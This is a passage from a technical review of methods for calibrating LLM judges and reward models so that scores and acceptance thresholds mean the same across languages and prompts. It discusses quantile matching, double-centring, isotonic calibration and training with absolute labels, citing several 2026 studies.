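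Subasic and colleagues tested 17 correction methods on four judges and five data sets with human ratings. Fourteen improved significantly on the judges' raw ratings, and quantile matching ranked first overall. The median rank correlation with human ratings was 0.494 both before and after correction. This is expected for quantile matching, which uses an increasing curve and so preserves the order of the scores.

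The experiment matched each judge to human raters overall and did not compare languages. The matching uses only the two distributions, not which human rating belongs to which response. Shuffling the human ratings among the responses would give the same curve, so even a judge that rated at random could, after matching, have a distribution similar to that of the human raters.

*Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization* (Guo, Wakaki et al., 2026) applies both kinds of correction in reinforcement learning where a model answers the same question in several languages. The reward is each answer's similarity to a reference answer, not a score from a preference-trained reward model. Similarity scores vary by language pair even when the meaning is the same, and this offset affects which language the model learns to favour.

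The first correction subtracts a share λ of the language pair's offset, which is estimated from texts with the same meaning in both languages. A λ below 1 would be a cautious choice when the estimate is noisy. The second correction replaces the similarity score with its percentile for that language pair. Across five benchmarks, a small Qwen model averaged 32.15 with the method and 30.42 with ordinary GRPO. For a small Llama model, the gain was only 0.11 points. The method also learns which languages to sample, so these gains do not measure the effect of the correction alone.

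### Calibrating to human labels

Human labels can show what a score means in absolute terms, which comparisons between languages cannot. One easy way to use them is to put rated examples in an LLM judge's prompt, but the workplace audit by Lyu and Thompson suggests that this is unreliable. When their Qwen judge rated responses one at a time, its ratings averaged 1.09 points below the workers'. Adding a worked example with real ratings increased the shortfall to 2.01 points. When the Qwen judge rated all responses together, averaging five sets of ratings instead of using one only reduced the shortfall from 1.58 points to 1.54.

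Lyu and Thompson then corrected the judge's ratings with isotonic regression, which finds the non-decreasing function that best predicts the worker's rating from the judge's. They fitted it on four-fifths of the tasks, tested it on the rest, and rotated the groups until every task had been in the test set. The table shows the error in the share of responses judged acceptable across 32 judge configurations. Except in the last two rows, a response counts as acceptable if its score is 7 or higher.

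| Method | Median error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ratings | 24.0 points | 58.1 points |
| Subtract the average bias | 11.2 points | 35.2 points |
| Shift and rescale | 11.6 points | 39.6 points |
| Calibrate to the mean rating | 10.7 points | 39.6 points |
| Calibrate the chance of acceptance | 0.0 points | 0.1 points |
| Use the same chance for every response | 0.0 points | 0.0 points |

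Calibrating to the mean rating reduced the average bias to at most 0.003 points but left a median acceptance error of 10.7 percentage points, because predicted averages vary much less than individual ratings. The best calibrated judge explains 8.5% of the variance in the workers' ratings, which have a standard deviation of 1.94, so its calibrated scores have a standard deviation of only about √0.085 × 1.94 = 0.57. The workers' mean is 6.97, just below the cut-off of 7. If the calibrated scores follow a bell curve around that mean, about 48% are 7 or higher, compared with 61.1% of the workers' ratings. This error of 13 percentage points is close to the median in the table.

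Calibrating the chance of acceptance avoids this error. For each judge rating, the curve estimates the probability that a worker would give the response at least 7, and the average of these probabilities is the estimated acceptance rate. The method in the last row of the table estimates this rate equally well without a judge. It assigns every response the share of acceptable responses in the fitting data as its probability, so it can't be used to distinguish one response from another.

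A correct total therefore doesn't show that individual decisions are correct, or even that a filter will accept the right share of responses. If a judge's scores carry little information, most responses will have a calibrated probability near 61%, and a filter with a 50% threshold will pass almost all of them. Calibrating each language separately has the same limitation, because giving every response in a language the same probability would reproduce that language's acceptance rate.

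The 8.5% figure may understate how useful the judges are, because no judge can predict the part of a rating that reflects one worker's opinion. Repeated ratings would show how well the calibrated scores predict a typical worker's view.

Lyu and Thompson also tested whether a judge can reduce the number of human labels needed to estimate the workers' average rating or acceptance rate. They combined human labels for some tasks with corrected judge ratings for the rest. A linear correction that explains 8.5% of the variance can reduce the standard error by at most 1 − √(1 − 0.085), or 4.3%, which is equivalent to having about 9% more labels. In their simulations, the combined estimates were usually no more precise than the human labels alone.

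### Double-centring

Double-centring needs no human labels, but it corrects a different quantity. In *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges*, Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026) had six LLM judges score the same AI agents' outputs on 55 software tasks in eight languages. Which judges were stricter depended on the language. On a 0–100 scale, GPT-4o's scores averaged 35.6 points higher than GPT-5.4's in English and 11.3 points lower in Spanish.

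The method estimates how much a judge's average in one language departs from what its overall strictness and that language's overall average would predict:

β̂(ℓ, b) = S̄(ℓ, b) − S̄(·, b) − S̄(ℓ, ·) + S̄(·, ·)

S̄(ℓ, b) is judge b's average score in language ℓ. The next two terms are the judge's average over all languages and the language's average over all judges, and the last is the overall average. Subtracting β̂ from the judge's scores leaves a corrected average of:

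S̄(·, b) + S̄(ℓ, ·) − S̄(·, ·)

Double-centring leaves the language's average S̄(ℓ, ·) in place, so it cannot remove a shift that all the judges share. Mahmood and colleagues acknowledge this and write that correcting such a shift would require an external anchor, such as human labels.

In the published averages from the 23-language study, the four judges rate Hindi responses higher than English ones by between 0.26 points (M-Prometheus) and 0.60 points (Qwen), with an average of 0.46. Double-centring would make the difference 0.46 for every judge, so a fixed threshold would still favour Hindi responses.

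Mahmood and colleagues measure success by how closely the judges' rankings by average score agree across languages. On data from M-RewardBench, with five judges and seven languages, the rank correlation between languages rose from 0.430 to 0.900. Much of this gain follows from the formula, because the judges' corrected averages differ only by S̄(·, b), which does not depend on the language, so the judges have the same order in every language. On the data used to estimate β̂, the correlation would be exactly 1 unless judges tied.

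The gain on new data also depends on whether the judges' language-specific differences persist. In the software benchmark, Mahmood and colleagues estimated β̂ on some tasks and tested it on others, where the correction raised the correlation from 0.650 to 0.902. This is evidence that the differences are fairly stable across tasks, but not that the common order is correct. If a judge scores differently in Spanish because it understands Spanish better, the correction removes useful information.

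They also report that the judges' agreement with human preferences on M-RewardBench rose from 68.7% to 76.6%. This is their only comparison with human judgements, but it does not test acceptance rates. Subtracting the same constant from both responses' scores would not change which response a judge prefers, so the gain must come from scores that already compare the two responses or from another step in the calculation.

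### Data needs and group identification

The data needed for a correction depends on what is being corrected. Correcting offsets between languages requires no human labels if parallel data is available. Based on the 18.8% interaction in the 23-language study, 100 responses translated into two languages would be enough to estimate the difference between the languages' acceptance rates at a median threshold to within about 5 percentage points, and 400 would narrow that to about 2.4. With 100 unrelated responses in each language, the margin would be about 11 points.

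Calibrating to human labels takes more work. Estimating the share of acceptable responses to within 5 percentage points takes about 385 labels for one language, or nearly 9,000 for 23 languages. A calibration curve for each of the 23 languages, with 100 labels in each of five score ranges, would take 11,500. Languages with few raters are the hardest to calibrate and may also need it most. A developer also has to repeat the work after replacing the evaluator.

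Every group-specific correction also requires the filter to identify the group correctly. Zhou and colleagues warn that language identification is less reliable for low-resource languages. Text that mixes languages can receive the wrong threshold.

Identifying the language is easier in reinforcement learning, because the developer chooses which language to request. Guo and colleagues still rely on a language detector, and give zero reward to any response it classifies as not being in the requested language. Topics are harder to separate than languages. A question about software for medical billing could belong to medicine, finance or coding, and the correction would depend on which label the developer chose.

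## Can training make scores comparable from the start?

Training can make scores comparable across prompts and languages if the loss increases when all of one group's scores shift together. A loss based only on preferences between responses to the same prompt does not change under such a shift, so developers have to add absolute ratings, labels for acceptable and unacceptable responses, or comparisons across prompts or languages. Several recent evaluators learn from absolute labels and give more meaningful scores overall, but their main tests pool all inputs. Those tests therefore do not show whether acceptance rates at a shared threshold become more equal across groups.

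### What each added term fixes

The simplest addition is a human rating h for each response, with a squared-error loss:

loss = [r(x, y) − h]²

If the model's errors in a language average zero, adding d to every score in that language raises the average squared error by d². Stretching the scores also raises it. Training on ratings can therefore determine both the factor a(x) and the constant b(x).

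Labels for acceptable and unacceptable responses give the scale a zero point. Dai and colleagues did this with safety labels for their cost model. For a reward model, the added term is:

loss = −log sigmoid(s · r(x, y))

Here s is +1 if raters accept the response and −1 if they do not. In the earlier example, the contract summaries score 3.0 and 1.0 and the refund emails score −0.5 and −2.5, and raters accept only the higher-scoring response in each pair. The label term totals 1.36 for the summaries and 1.05 for the emails. If each pair keeps its 2-point gap, the total is lowest, at 0.63, when the scores are +1 and −1. Training therefore moves both pairs to the same level, and a cut-off of 0 then gives the right decision on all four responses.

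This term can conflict with the Bradley-Terry loss. Suppose 95% of raters would accept each of two answers, but 90% prefer the first. The label term is lowest when both answers score 2.9, while the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the first scores 2.2 higher than the second. No pair of scores minimizes both, so training ends with scores that minimize neither. A developer who needs accurate probabilities of both acceptance and preference could train a separate output for each.

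Comparisons between responses to different prompts use the usual loss with a different pair:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(x₁, A) − r(x₂, B))

When training compares responses to different prompts, the difference b(x₁) − b(x₂) no longer cancels. If these comparisons link all the prompts, the scores can shift only by one constant added to all of them, which adjusting the threshold can account for.

People may find it hard to say whether a good poem is better than a good program, but a developer can avoid that comparison by treating a response and its translation as a tie. For a score difference of d, the loss is −½ log sigmoid(d) − ½ log sigmoid(−d), which is 0.69 when the two versions score the same and 2.51 when they are 5 points apart. These ties make scores comparable across languages but not across topics, because a constant added to the scores for every version of a prompt still cancels in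 d.

Bilingual raters can compare responses across languages when the translations are not equally good. If the responses have similar scores, n comparisons give an estimate of the offset between two languages with a standard error of about 2/√n points. A margin of error of 0.2 points therefore requires 400 comparisons per language, or 8,800 to link 22 languages to English. Zhu and colleagues' correction for overrated AI models also uses comparisons between groups, but the two responses in each comparison answer the same prompt.

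Centring penalties need no extra labels, but they fix less. The usual aim is to keep the average of all scores near zero:

penalty = λ · (average score)²

The two languages have average scores of 0 and 5, each with a standard deviation of 5. Lowering every score by 2.5 brings the overall average to zero and removes the penalty, but the languages' averages are now −2.5 and 2.5. At a cut-off of 0, the acceptance rates are still 30.9% and 69.1%.

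A developer could instead centre each pair, with the penalty λ · [r(x, chosen) + r(x, rejected)]². This sets b(x), but at the wrong level unless the pair contains one good and one bad response. A pair of excellent answers and a pair of useless ones would both average zero, so a cut-off of 0 would pass one answer from each. Centring each language's average score is reasonable on parallel data, but on other data it assumes that average quality is the same across languages, as do the corrections applied after training.

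The table shows which levels each addition fixes, assuming that the labels cover every group.

| Added to same-prompt preferences | One prompt relative to others | One language relative to others | All scores together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Not fixed | Not fixed | Not fixed |
| Absolute ratings | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Acceptable or unacceptable labels | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Comparisons that link all prompts | Fixed | Fixed | Not fixed |
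| Ties between translations | Not fixed | Fixed | Not fixed |
| Centring the overall average | Not fixed | Not fixed | Fixed |
| Centring each pair | Fixed, but ignores quality | Fixed, but ignores quality | Fixed |

### Evaluators trained on absolute labels

*WildReward* takes its labels from users' reactions in real conversations with chatbots. An LLM reads the user's next message and sorts it into one of five categories. The researchers left out the neutral category and numbered the other four: rejection (1), correction of an error (2), continued engagement (3) and explicit satisfaction (4). They trained on about 186,000 labelled responses, without any preference pairs. Their method, ordinal regression, predicts the probability that a label y is above each of the three boundaries:

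loss = −Σₖ [1(y > k) · log P(y > k) + 1(y ≤ k) · log(1 − P(y > k))], for k = 1, 2, 3

The expression 1(·) equals 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise. The score is 1 plus the sum of the three probabilities, so probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give a score of 2.6. If the labels included Hindi, moving every Hindi score up would change these probabilities and raise the loss, but the training data contains only English and Chinese.

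The model's calibration error of 2.76% was measured on pairs of responses. The researchers used half the pairs to fit a curve that converts score differences into confidences, then measured the error on the other half. ArmoRM, another reward model, had an error of 8.81%. Adding the same offset to both scores in a pair doesn't change their difference, so neither figure measures the level of the scores.

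*WildReward* includes a more relevant test on 948 held-out responses. It measures how often a response that users liked scores higher than one they disliked, even when the two answer different prompts. The model did better than several reward models trained on preference pairs, which is evidence that absolute labels make scores more comparable across prompts. However, the same method labelled both the training and test data, which gives the model an advantage. A pooled measure like this can also hide an offset between groups. In the earlier example, a 5-point offset lowered the pooled measure by only 2.7 percentage points.

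Better comparability did not improve ordering on every benchmark. The larger version of the model orders 86.0% of RewardBench pairs correctly, compared with 95.1% for the best preference-trained model in the comparison. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where style can mislead the evaluator, the larger version has the highest accuracy, at 69.7%.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) combines preference pairs with a fixed rating scale. Its Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model (OPRM) gives a probability for each rating from 1 to 9. The probability that the chosen response wins is the chance that its rating is higher than the rejected response's:

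P(chosen wins) = Σ p(chosen = i) · p(rejected = j), over all i > j

The bounded scale alone does not determine how high the ratings should be. If the model is certain that the chosen response is a 9 and the rejected one an 8, the probability that the chosen response is rated higher is 1, and it is also 1 for ratings of 2 and 1. The researchers therefore added labels of bad, normal or good, which correspond to ratings of 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9. In the basic version of the method, only ratings inside the labelled ranges count toward the probability, so a good response rated 2 contributes nothing, even if the bad response is rated 1. The final version widens these ranges so that training continues to push the two ratings apart.

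The table shows the results on RewardBench for the versions with 32 billion parameters.

| Model | Accuracy on quality levels | Calibration error | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base language model | 69.56% | 26.72% | Not reported |
| OPRM, preferences only | 81.04% | 10.62% | 91.3% |
| OPRM with quality labels | 90.90% | 5.18% | 88.9% |

The researchers calculated the calibration error on the three quality levels, using labels checked by GPT-4o and people. The paper calls the first column "accuracy", which probably means the share of responses given the right level, since it differs from the pairwise accuracy reported for the same models. If so, the quality labels raised that share by almost 10 percentage points while pairwise accuracy fell slightly. A developer choosing between the two versions by pairwise accuracy would have picked the one with less reliable levels.

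This is closer to pointwise calibration than the result for *WildReward*, but it still averages over the whole benchmark. A model could have an overall error of 5% but much larger errors in opposite directions on two topics.

Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, describe an unreleased judge for English and Indian languages that learns from both rankings and absolute scores. It reads two responses, rates the helpfulness of each and says which is better. Training by reinforcement learning gives it 4 points for the correct ranking and then adds:

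−1.2 · H₁.₅(error in ranking score) − 0.6 · [H₁(error in first rating) + H₁(error in second rating)]

H is the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors and linearly with large ones. If both ratings are 2 points too high, the ranking doesn't change, but the judge loses 1.8 points. The penalty therefore discourages offsets, as long as the labels are comparable between languages.

The judge scores 90.8% on RM-Bench, against 87.3% for a judge with about nine times as many parameters, but that benchmark tests pairwise comparisons. Raj and colleagues also brought the distribution of the judge's ranking scores much closer to that of the labels, without losing accuracy. Neither result shows whether a given helpfulness rating means the same thing in Hindi and Tamil. Another AI model produced the preference labels for the Indian languages, and the researchers have not checked the judge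 against human preferences in those languages.

### Graded preferences do not fix the level

Labellers can also say how much better one response is, such as "slightly better" or "significantly better". Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, treat these grades as an ordered scale and learn the thresholds between them. For a grade between thresholds t₁ and t₂, the probability is:

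P(grade) = sigmoid(t₂ − Δ) − sigmoid(t₁ − Δ), where Δ = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

With thresholds of 1 and 3 and a score difference of 2, the probability is 46%. Adding 50 to both scores does not change it. These thresholds divide score differences, so they cannot serve as cut-offs for single responses.

The grades do add information about a(x). All prompts share the same thresholds, so "significantly better" should correspond to a similar score difference on each prompt. On new comparisons, the models predicted the grade to within one step about 85% of the time. Older methods also don't fix the level of the scores. Llama 2's training, for example, required a larger score difference for stronger preferences, which constrains only the difference.

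Kaufmann and colleagues infer the strength of a preference from signals such as how quickly the labeller answered. Some people answer quickly whatever the question, so the method can compare response times only within one person's answers. In simulations, it matched ordinary Bradley-Terry training while using 61% to 83% of the data. Like Bradley-Terry training, it learns score differences, so b(x) remains unconstrained.

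### Can pairwise training reduce false positives?

In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue for less training on absolute labels. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, and developers usually train it on steps labeled correct or incorrect. The model they started from, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, accepted 95.36% of correct steps but also 69.34% of incorrect ones. Unbalanced data may be part of the cause, since 73.1% of the steps in one widely used data set are correct.

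Their method, PRISM, trains on pairs of a correct and an incorrect step that follow the same partial solution. They rewrite the two scores as an average a and a lead m. The pairwise loss, −log sigmoid(m), does not depend on a. The usual pointwise loss does:

loss = −log(a + m/2) − log(1 − a + m/2)

For any lead, this loss is lowest at *a* = 0.5, so pointwise training pulls every such pair towards the same level. Agrawal and colleagues call *a* "a nuisance quantity" because it cancels when a language model learns which step to prefer, but a filter with a fixed cut-off depends on *a*.

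They also claim that pairwise training gives fewer false positives at the same true-positive rate, meaning the model accepts fewer incorrect steps while accepting the same share of correct ones. Their proof assumes that pairwise training raises the score of every correct step by δ and lowers the score of every incorrect step by δ, at least in distribution. The threshold must then rise by δ to keep the true-positive rate the same, so an incorrect step passes only if its old score was at least 2δ above the old threshold.

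This does not contradict the invariance result, because each model in the proof has its own threshold. If training added 50 to every score, the threshold would rise by 50 and no decision would change. The proof compares two models on all steps together, whereas the acceptance-rate gap is between two groups scored by the same model and held to the same threshold.

An invented example shows that both can be true. In each language, Model P scores correct answers 6 points higher than incorrect ones on average, and it has no offset between languages. Model Q has a gap of 8 points between correct and incorrect answers, but it scores one language 5 points higher than the other. Scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 5, the two languages are equally common, and each model's threshold accepts 80% of all correct answers.

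| Model | Incorrect answers accepted overall | In the lower-scoring language | In the higher-scoring language |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 36.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Q | 28.3% | 12.5% | 44.0% |

Model Q makes fewer mistakes overall, but it accepts more wrong answers than model P in the higher-scoring language.

In PRISM's headline result, the share of incorrect steps accepted fell from 69.34% to 47.13%, but the share of correct steps accepted also fell, from 95.36% to 87.30%. Raising the original model's threshold would have lowered both too. Stronger evidence comes from a comparison over many thresholds, in which PRISM had fewer errors of one kind for a given rate of the other. PRISM started from a model that already had pointwise training, which may be why its scores still work with an ordinary cut-off.

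### Labels can carry the offset

Noise in absolute ratings is the easier problem, because averaging more ratings reduces it. In the workplace data, ratings had a standard deviation of 1.94 points on the nine-point scale. At that level of variation, estimating the difference between two languages' averages to within 0.25 points would take about 460 independent ratings per language.

More ratings do not help if two groups of raters use the scale differently. Suppose Hindi raters score responses 1 point higher than English raters do for the same quality. The model then minimizes its squared-error loss by scoring Hindi responses 1 point too high. A calibration test that uses ratings from the same people would not reveal this error. User reactions could have a similar bias, because speakers of some languages may be less inclined to complain to a chatbot or thank it.

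*WildReward* shows how strongly a small bias in the labels can affect a model. Users often complain when a chatbot correctly refuses a harmful request, and the researchers corrected 572 labels based on such complaints, about 0.3% of the data. Without this correction, the smaller version of the model fell from 90.4% to 28.5% accuracy on pairs where the refusal was better, and rose from 72.0% to 97.0% on pairs where the helpful answer was better. Pairwise accuracy revealed this bias towards answering only because each pair contained both a refusal and an answer.

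One remedy is to estimate each rater's strictness along with the scores:

expected rating = r(x, y) + u(rater)

This fails if every rater works in only one language. Raising all Hindi scores by 1 and lowering u by 1 for every Hindi rater gives the same predicted ratings, so we cannot separate the model's offset from the raters' habits. The groups need a link, such as bilingual raters who score responses in both languages, but this assumes that each of them is equally strict in both. Having both groups rate translations of the same responses avoids that assumption, but requires the translations to be equally good.
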